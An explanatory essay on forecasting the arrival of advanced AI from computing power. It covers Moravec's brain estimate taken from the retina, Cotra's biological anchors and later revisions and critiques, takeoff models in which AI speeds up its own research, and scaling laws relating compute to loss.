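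The timing fits, but in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned Moravec's choice of examples. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because they expected slow computers to hold them back. They chose problems where they thought the obstacle was programs' lack of knowledge, and Moravec had not shown that faster machines helped there. Hanson also asked whose computing power mattered. If it was the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest.

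In reply, Moravec sketched a model in which 1,000 researchers reach human-level AI in year 20, when their ordinary computers become powerful enough. If the funder keeps only ten researchers and buys them supercomputers, they have the necessary power in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Four days earlier in the exchange, he had called computing power the "pacing factor" for AI under the circumstances of the time, and had granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly had plenty of it. The claim that computing power sets the pace is easier to defend than the claim that it is enough for AI, but it cannot support a date by itself, because a forecaster would also have to know when something else becomes scarcer than compute.

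### The retina estimate

For the 1998 estimate, Moravec started from a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers had already imitated.

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports edges or motion in one patch of the image. The retina refreshes the whole image about ten times a second, which makes 10⁷ detections per second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
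3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If all its tissue does equally demanding work, matching the brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain by volume, is the weakest. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but gives no exact area, so his scaling factor is rough. A 1,500-cubic-centimetre brain is 30,000 times as large as a retina of one square centimetre, and 100,000 times as large as one of about 0.3 square centimetres. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, objected in the peer commentary that the retina is flat and highly specialised, and may be a poor guide to the cortex. He also noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, while his own rough calculation from signals between groups of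 cortical cells came to 10¹⁶ instructions per second. Moravec defended the use of volume by arguing that evolution could as easily have built two small neurons as one large one, and should therefore get the most computation from each unit of tissue. He accepted that the retina might be either more efficient or less efficient than the rest of the brain.

Moravec found some support for his estimate in chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is one thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent measurement of that share, and a different guess would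 have supported a different estimate.

Moravec estimated when 10¹⁴ instructions per second would cost about $1,000. He thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to do what any person could, so AI had to wait for cheap machines. By extrapolating the price of computing, he predicted that the hardware would reach that price in the 2020s. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and movement and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within half a century, or by about 2048.

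Moravec's requirements and dates had shifted repeatedly. By his own account, his first estimate, written up in 1974, was 10¹² operations per second, which he thought an Apollo-scale project could supply in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed in about twenty years. In the mid-1980s he switched to scaling up from the retina by number of neurons, which gave 10¹³, and predicted a $10,000 computer of that speed by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead and reached 10¹⁴, but computing costs were falling faster by then, so he could predict a $1,000 computer of that speed by about 2030. Each time he raised the requirement, he also had a new price target or faster progress to offset the increase.

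### Other ways to measure a brain

Most other forecasters have counted signals between neurons. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Kurzweil multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. The projection generously assumes that the growth rate of computing would keep rising and that calculations for neural networks would cost at most a hundredth as much as ordinary ones. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, he halved the requirement but kept the date.

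Kurzweil argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude in the estimate of the brain's computing power would move the date by only a few years. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, a tenfold error moves the date by 3.3 years. At 41% a year, the growth rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's data-centre chips, the shift is 6.7 years.

Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) gave a range for the brain's computing power, with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second as the lower end. For the upper end, Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (the connections between them), 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5×10¹² operations per second. Depending on whether speed doubled every 12 or 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure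 between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for access to such machines.

Both writers knew that hardware alone would not be enough. Kurzweil called it "necessary but not sufficient" and expected engineers to copy the brain's design from detailed scans. Bostrom guessed that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough by about 2012.

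The most careful review is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four kinds of estimate. Published estimates based on counting signals ranged from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second. These differ mainly in the assumed number of synapses and how often neurons fire, so they are all unreliable if counting signals is the wrong approach. Models that include more biological detail require far more computation. One neuroscientist estimated that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take 4×10²⁹ FLOP/s.

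Carlsmith thought it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He put less weight on estimates scaled up from the retina, because researchers don't know how much computation it takes to replicate the retina fully or how closely it resembles other brain tissue.

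Carlsmith's range, like any figure taken from a brain, does not set a minimum for computing power, which the weak form of the hardware argument requires. He compares it to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough but not how few a better design would need.

### Running a mind and finding one

Every estimate above gives the speed needed to run the right program once somebody has it. To get the program, developers must write it, copy it from a brain or produce it by training.

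Attempts to copy a brain have gone badly even where computers were powerful enough. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. At Moravec's rate of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, simulating the worm needs 0.3 MIPS, less than a PDP-10 supplied. Yet according to Carlsmith, nobody by 2020 had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers still could not measure much of what happens inside and between the cells. This counts heavily against dates for AI's arrival that rely on copying the brain.

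AI developers succeeded by training programs, which takes far more computation than using the finished program once. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Moravec expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own and then copy the results into every robot, but he left these larger computers out of the calculation that produced his date.

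The factor of 1,000 was also much too small for today's models. A computer performing 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 160,000 years to complete the estimated 5×10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4, and a computer 1,000 times faster would take 160 years. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs about 6×10¹⁹ operations per second, or 600,000 times Moravec's figure for the brain.

Running a model can take less computing power than estimates based on the brain suggest. Suppose a language model uses 10¹¹ stored numbers to produce each fragment of a word, with one multiplication and one addition per number, and writes 50 fragments a second. It then performs 10¹³ operations per second, a tenth of Moravec's figure for the brain. A forecaster who compared only running speeds would have missed training, the step that demanded the most hardware. Later forecasters therefore estimated training compute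 instead.

### How the forecasts turned out

Single chips reached 10¹⁴ operations per second well before 2026. Carlsmith's 2020 example, Nvidia's V100, offered about that speed for roughly $10,000. Nvidia's later H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI puts its 2025 price at $26,000, which gives 4×10¹³ operations per second per $1,000. The Blackwell generation offers up to twice as much per $1,000, or about 8×10¹³. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so Moravec's $1,000 is about $2,000 today, which buys around 1.5×10¹⁴ operations per second at Blackwell prices. Moravec's forecast for the 2020s was therefore close, although nobody sells a small slice of such a chip and these prices exclude the rest of the computer.

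| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | about 10¹² | $1 million of computers | 1986 | 10,000-fold short |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s | Close, if AI chips count |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2×10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | about 2023 | About 600-fold short |
| Bostrom, 1998, lower figure | 10¹⁴ | Fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 | Reached by 2005 |
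| Bostrom, 1998, upper figure | 10¹⁷ | Fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 | Reached by 2020 |

The result for Kurzweil uses the H100's 2023 price of $30,000. The results for Bostrom use the speeds of two supercomputers, IBM's Blue Gene/L (2.6×10¹⁴ operations per second) and Japan's Fugaku (about 4×10¹⁷).

Moravec's forecast succeeds only if a FLOP is counted as an instruction, but the two are different. An instruction on an ordinary processor may fetch a number from memory, compare two values or select the next step, and Moravec took his MIPS figures from tests that mix such tasks. An AI chip's rating counts only arithmetic, and at peak speed. An ordinary processor with 16 cores, each completing three instructions per tick at 5 billion ticks a second, executes 2.4×10¹¹ instructions per second, about 1/400 of what his forecast requires. His forecast has so far failed for the kind of general-purpose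 computer he had in mind.

In a 1998 exchange, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen told Moravec that the cheap machine he predicted might contain specialised hardware. Moravec thought the advantage of such hardware might be fleeting, but his predicted date held up only because of it. Counting AI chips is partly reasonable, because detecting edges across an image is repetitive arithmetic, which they do well. Nobody knows whether the rest of the brain's work suits them equally.

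The shortfall is clearer for memory. Moravec held that a machine needs about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, so matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of that.

The arrival of capable AI in the predicted decade is weaker evidence for the argument than it looks. A forecaster who was free to choose the estimate of the brain's computing power and the price of the machine could have matched an arrival at almost any time over about four decades. The supercomputer Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure in 2005, but if computing power per dollar grows by 41% to 49% a year, $1,000 will not buy Bostrom's upper figure of 10¹⁷ until about 2043 to 2046. Moravec still deserves some credit. By his account, many experienced AI researchers in 1998 thought a few centuries more believable than a few decades, and his view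 that they were underrating scale has held up much better than theirs.

In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that Blue Gene/L had exceeded Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power without any dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human minds in almost every field) by 2033 below 50%. Moravec had predicted that AI researchers would not have supercomputers to experiment with, and they did not have Blue Gene/L. The episode is therefore only a partial test, but it does show that people can have enough hardware without having AI.

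The most likely explanation is a common cause, cheaper computing. It made 10¹⁴ operations per second affordable for ordinary buyers, and it also helped developers train much larger models. The two events could therefore fall in the same decade even if Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ has no special importance.

McCarthy was right that hardware would not be enough without new ideas. Nobody has tested his claim that a well-programmed computer of 1976 could match a person, and whether AI now needs more compute to advance is a separate question. His concession that the path to AI might include a million-fold increase in processing power has held up best. Developers did use that much more, and then increased it by more than another million-fold to train the models.

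## How do forecasters turn training compute into dates?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast based on training compute in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, which gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI. Her assumption about hardware has held up fairly well, but many forecasters now think 2052 looks late, mainly because algorithms have improved much faster than she expected.

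Cotra defined a transformative model as a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies were running. She put a probability distribution on the FLOP needed to train such a model with 2020 methods. She then projected how much compute a developer could buy in each later year, and how far better algorithms would have lowered the requirement by then. Open Philanthropy had asked for the forecast, and Scott Alexander expected it to affect millions of dollars in grants (*Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten, 2022).

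### Six estimates of the compute required

The brain proves that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra tried to estimate how much compute had "trained" it. Epoch AI describes her six estimates, which she called biological anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. Those 32 years are about 10⁹ seconds, so Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives a total of about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency, and because a low figure would imply that some models trained by 2020 had a good chance of being transformative, though none was.

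The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. At about 3,000 FLOP/s per animal over a billion years, the total is roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three further anchors assume an artificial neural network that does about as much computation as a brain:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon × number of data points

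A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which is three to four words for a language model. The horizon is the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at every word, so its horizon is about one second. A model that learns to run research projects might get feedback only when a project ends. The number of data points depends on the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Cotra inferred both from existing neural networks.

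The genome anchor also starts from the brain's speed, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Median requirement in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
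| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six estimates are far too low. She regarded the horizon as the largest source of uncertainty.

### What a developer could afford

Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years, levelling off after about a millionfold gain. She assumed the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output, which would grow 3% a year. She based the 1% limit on projects such as the Manhattan Project. She also assumed that, for most anchors, better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor.

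These assumptions gave a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for later dates, because researchers would have found other routes to transformative AI by then.

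One of her intermediate results is easy to check against a real model. At 4×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $1 billion buys 4×10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released that year, took 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

### How much of the date depends on Moore's law

A simplified version of the calculation shows which assumptions matter most. It replaces the six distributions with a single requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP, close to the middle of Cotra's weighted range. Algorithmic progress halves that requirement every three years from 2020, without limit. The calculation measures the economy by US GDP, which was about $21 trillion in 2020. All other values are Cotra's.

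From 2025, effective compute (compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) grows by a factor of 2.35 a year, the product of 1.32 from price-performance, 1.41 from spending and 1.26 from algorithms. Spending reaches its limit in 2042, at about $400 billion for one training run, and growth in effective compute drops to a factor of 1.71 a year. The training run becomes affordable in 2049, three years before Cotra's median. Each row of the table changes one assumption.

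| Assumption changed | Year affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2049 |
| Price-performance doubles every 1.7 years | 2044 |
| Price-performance doubles every 2 years | 2046 |
| Price-performance doubles every 3.5 years | 2053 |
| Price-performance stops improving in 2025 | 2074 |
| Spending stays at $1 billion | 2061 |
| Spending stops at 0.1% of output | 2053 |
| Requirement is 10³² FLOP | 2038 |
| Requirement is 10³⁷ FLOP | 2057 |
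| Algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020 | 2033 |

Varying the hardware doubling time from 1.7 to 3.5 years, which covers most of the proposed range, moves the date by about nine years. Replacing the short-horizon requirement with the long-horizon one moves it by 19 years. The limit on spending matters more than its growth rate. If spending doubled every year instead of every two, it would reach the limit sooner, but the date would still be 2049.

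A complete halt in hardware progress matters much more. The date of 2074 assumes that algorithms will by then have cut the compute requirement about 240,000-fold. If they could cut it only 1,000-fold, the training run would not become affordable until about 2260. This gives some support to the blogger nostalgebraist's objection that Cotra's model is a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law continues. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) replies that this is only one of many background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth. That comparison understates the risk, since chips are far more likely to stop improving than a meteor is to strike. But the effect of a halt depends on the other inputs. If algorithms improve threefold a year, stopping hardware progress in 2025 delays the date only from 2033 to 2035.

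*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figures for compute prices, spending and algorithms with answers to similar questions in a forecasting tournament. Much of the gap between the resulting dates came from different forecasts of how quickly compute prices would halve.

### Cotra's revision of 2022

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. She gave a 15% probability that it would arrive by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% in her 2020 forecast) and 60% by 2050.

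Her main reason was a lower bar for transformative AI. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research. If producing an automated scientist would take ten more years of that research, and AI makes the research ten times faster, it would take one year.

The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. In 2020 Cotra had expected that a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which would take long, compute-intensive training episodes to teach. A model that speeds up AI research by writing code might not need that ability. She therefore gave weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second. Shortening the horizon to one second from 32 seconds,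 the middle of her original short-horizon range, lowers the requirement from 10³² to about 3×10³⁰ FLOP and moves the date in the simplified calculation from 2038 to 2034.

Her only change that directly concerned hardware prices was to assume that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had previously thought. She left the growth rate unchanged. This correction alone moves the date in the simplified calculation from 2049 to 2044. But the calculation then no longer matches Grok 4, because $1 billion would have bought about 4×10²⁷ FLOP in 2025, eight times the estimate for that model. Either the largest training runs cost much less than $1 billion, or the correction was too large.

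### Do biological quantities constrain engineered systems?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and engineered machines use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about one from a figure for the other. In the essay, he debates an imagined Hans Moravec, who defends his forecast with a very regular graph of computing power. The real Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Yudkowsky argued that a smooth trend in hardware can be real without giving any information about when somebody will find a design that works.

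Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of this criticism concerned assumptions the report explicitly does not make. Cotra considered training one enormous model with the methods of 2020 because that route is unusually wasteful, so its date gives a soft upper bound on when some route will produce transformative AI. She did not predict that developers would build it that way. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky also accepted that AI might come much earlier or later for reasons outside the model. A breakthrough in algorithms might remove the need for so much trial and error, or some crucial tasks might prove impossible to learn by trial and error, however much developers spend.

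This reply defends 2052 better as an upper bound than as a median. If a wasteful method becomes affordable in 2052, the most likely date for any method should be earlier. Yudkowsky drew that conclusion, reasoning that either existing methods would succeed soon or, if they needed until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. According to Astral Codex Ten, the new paradigm he expected had not appeared by 2026. Forecasts have moved earlier because existing methods improved quickly. His argument that 2052 was too late has therefore held up better than his claim that calculations based on compute cannot work.

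### Does a spread of twenty orders of magnitude tell us anything?

Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, accepted Cotra's framework but doubted that it narrowed the range of dates. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022), he pointed out that her distribution gives non-negligible probability to compute requirements from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. Cotra also used single values for hardware, algorithms and spending, so the final result leaves out her uncertainty about them. Before reading the report, Barnett had expected AI in roughly 10 to 100 years, and he saw little reason to change that estimate.

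The simplified calculation supports him under Cotra's growth rates. A tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by 2.7 years while spending is rising freely, and by 4.3 years after spending reaches its limit. A range of twenty orders of magnitude in the requirement therefore produces a range of 54 to 86 years in the date. That range would be only 20 years if effective compute grew tenfold a year.

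Barnett expected that accounting honestly for uncertainty would make the distribution wider and later. One commenter replied that more uncertainty makes both early and late arrival more likely. Barnett favoured a later date because he thought hardware price-performance would keep doubling every three to four years, as it had in the previous decade, or slow down further. He put the chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic at about 80%. The same commenter suspected that chips specialised for AI would improve faster than computing in general, and so far has been right. Estimated doubling times for AI chips range from 1.7 to 2.6 years, which puts Cotra's 2.5 at the slow end.

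### Which assumptions held

Astral Codex Ten's retrospective relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison of Cotra's forecasts with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra came close on price-performance and company spending. Spending on AI chips rose 63% in 2025, while she had assumed that spending on the largest training runs would grow 41% a year from then on. She ignored the length of training runs, which also grew.

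Cotra's large error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten puts the gain she expected at about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's estimate is 200%, or a factor of three. She had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. She relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match the image classifier AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a model that nobody has trained yet.

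That adjustment explains only part of the error. With Hernandez and Brown's measured halving time of 16 months, the simplified calculation gives 2040. Cotra's slower rate gives 2049, and Epoch AI's faster one gives 2033. Astral Codex Ten attributes the rest of the error to the choice of task, arguing that few efficiency gains remained for matching AlexNet, which was already easy, while many remained for the hardest tasks.

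Cotra's forecast for the overall growth of effective compute is less clear. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective puts it at 3.6-fold a year, against an actual rate of 10.7-fold. But the doubling times she assumed from 2025 onwards together imply growth of only about 2.4-fold a year, so the gap may be wider than the retrospective suggests.

The anchors are harder to judge, because nobody will know what transformative AI requires until somebody builds it. Astral Codex Ten uses task lengths from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, to argue that the anchor with a horizon of seconds is ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training. A model trained largely to predict the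 next word may still be able to complete a task that takes hours. If so, METR's results support short training horizons, which Cotra came to favour in 2022.

### Models in which AI speeds up its own development

Cotra treated growth in price-performance, spending and algorithms as fixed trends. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, made them depend on each other in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, investment and human research improve chips and algorithms. Once AI can do part of that research, progress speeds up, and the better AI that results can do more of the research.

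Davidson estimated that effective compute must grow about 10,000-fold between an AI that could do 20% of the economy's tasks and one that could do all of them. At his starting growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, that would take ten years. With the feedback, it would take about three, according to Astral Codex Ten's account of the model. According to the same blog's retrospective, the feedback moved Cotra's median from 2053 to 2043.

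In 2025 Crox put Epoch AI's faster growth rates into Davidson's model and arrived at a date of about 2030 for full automation. The growth rates alone moved the date from about 2040 to late 2034, although Astral Codex Ten attributes the 2030 date to correcting them. Crox also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which lowered the effective compute for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2×10³² FLOP. The 2030 date therefore depends on a judgement, the 2.5% figure, as well as on measured trends.

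Barnett, the critic from 2022, wrote Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), which gives a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043. He defines transformative AI as AI that can automate most important tasks in the economy, whether as one system or many. To connect compute with ability, he uses scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. He also relies on evidence that average test scores rise smoothly as that error falls.

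He also expects compute to run short before data. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, and the best results come from increasing both at the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires only ten times as much data. He makes an exception for tasks with scarce training data, such as some in robotics.

Barnett suggests, more tentatively, that better hardware may cause much of the progress in algorithms. In several fields the two have improved at similar rates, perhaps because researchers need compute to test new methods, or because some methods work only at large scale. If he is right, a forecast that changes only the hardware rate understates how much hardware matters. If price-performance doubles every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5, the date in the simplified calculation moves from 2049 to 2053. If algorithmic progress also slows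 in the same proportion, the date moves to 2057.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes little use of comparisons with the human brain. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, came with a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching ten times its early-2025 level by December 2027. That is slower than the tripling Epoch AI estimates for 2025. The scenario's early dates therefore depend more on AI speeding up research than on unusually fast hardware growth.

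The AI Futures Project's later model estimates when an Automated Coder will exist, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters use METR's results to choose the length of coding task such a system must be able to complete, then estimate how much effective compute a model needs to reach it. Their mid-2026 update moved the forecast slightly earlier, and they think it also improved the model and the evidence behind it.

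This replaces a guess about biology with measurements of existing AI, but forecasters must still use judgement to choose the task length. Astral Codex Ten reports that the group thought AI would need to handle tasks lasting a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development.

### Growth rates as fixed assumptions

Some 2026 papers take the growth of compute as given and work out its consequences. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. It rounds the product, 11.25, down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute. On a log scale, hardware accounts for only 17% of that growth, investment 38% and algorithms 45%.

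If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for ten years, it would increase by a factor of 10 billion. Spending alone would grow about 9,500-fold. Buyers spent $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, or $240 billion at a yearly rate. From that base, chip spending in 2035 would be about 20 times current world economic output. The trend can't last that long, though it could hold for a few years.

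Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider a case without growth in investment. They assume that hardware and algorithms together cut the cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. This case is more believable, but because it concerns the price of abilities AI already has, it does not give a date for new ones.

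The economist Li Gan makes an even simpler assumption in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause in AI development agreed between two rival countries. Installed compute doubles every six months throughout the pause. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret. After two years it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have far more computing power. Because compute keeps growing, the agreement in Gan's main example stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. The assumed growth, a factor of four a year, is faster than the actual growth in 2025, and a limit on new chips during the pause would delay this deadline.

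### Forecasts without a hardware term

Other forecasters skip compute and extrapolate what AI can do. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) projects that the length of tasks that AI completes with 50% success will double about every 170 days for about two years, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028. From August 2025, that is about five doublings, or a 34-fold increase. Two working weeks are 80 hours, so the implied starting length is about 2.3 hours.

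Nothing in this arithmetic refers to chips or money, which is an advantage. The forecaster needs no figure for the brain and no estimate of algorithmic progress, and METR can check the result within months. But the trend comes from years in which developers increased training compute several-fold a year, and that growth is part of the slope:

task-length doublings per year = task-length doublings per doubling of effective compute × doublings of effective compute per year

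If task length doubles every 170 days, it doubles 2.15 times a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it doubles 3.3 times, so each doubling of effective compute would go with about 0.65 doublings in task length. Extending the trend unchanged assumes that the growth rate of effective compute and this ratio both stay the same, or that a rise in one offsets a fall in the other. A forecaster who expects the growth of compute to slow therefore needs a separate reason to keep the 170-day doubling time, such as AI making research more productive.

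## How much of AI's progress has come from compute?

Forecasts that predict AI timelines from compute assume that AI becomes more capable as developers use more compute. In the central estimates, compute accounts for 40% to 60% of the progress in language models, and better algorithms and data account for the rest. These shares are rough because some of the best algorithms help only at large scale, and because developers now use a lot of compute in ways that a count of training FLOP doesn't include.

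### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge of a problem. He attributed this to Moore's law, or more broadly to the falling cost of computation. In his account, researchers plan a project as if their computing power were fixed, so the easiest way to improve a program is to build in what they know about chess or speech. Soon after the project ends, far more computation becomes available, but the built-in knowledge makes it harder for the program to use that computation.

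Sutton's examples come from four fields. A program that relied on massive search beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, programs that also learned by playing against themselves succeeded at Go. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes. He concluded that researchers should concentrate on search and learning, the two methods that seemed able to use any amount of computation.

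"The Bitter Lesson" explains well which methods win when computation gets cheaper. It explains much less about how much of each success came from computation, since someone also had to invent the winning method. Sutton also does not count the cases where extra computation failed to help.

### What ten times more compute buys

Scaling laws put numbers on the relationship. They predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of text, and fitted this formula:

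L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not completely predictable. The second and third terms are the penalties for limited parameters and limited training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the results.

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow at about the same rate. If they do, the part of the loss above E falls as a power of training compute C:

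L − E ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives the scaling exponent γ as 0.154 for Hoffmann's models, so ten times more compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or 0.70.

Hoffmann's team used the formula to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6×10²³ FLOP. With ten times the compute, the best model would have about 220 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion training tokens, about 3.2 times as many of each. If Chinchilla's loss were 2.2, of which 1.9 was irreducible, this tenfold increase would cut the reducible part from 0.30 to 0.21 and the total to 2.11. The next tenfold increase would remove only another 0.06, and the one after that 0.04.

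Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that takes 2.8 years, and the next halving takes another 2.8 years if growth continues at that rate. If a developer instead increased its compute each year by an amount equal to its starting budget, the first tenfold increase would take nine years and the second would take 90. Steady gains therefore need exponentially growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured a lower γ of 0.093, using different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens. At that value, ten times more compute removes only 19% of the reducible loss, and halving the loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute.

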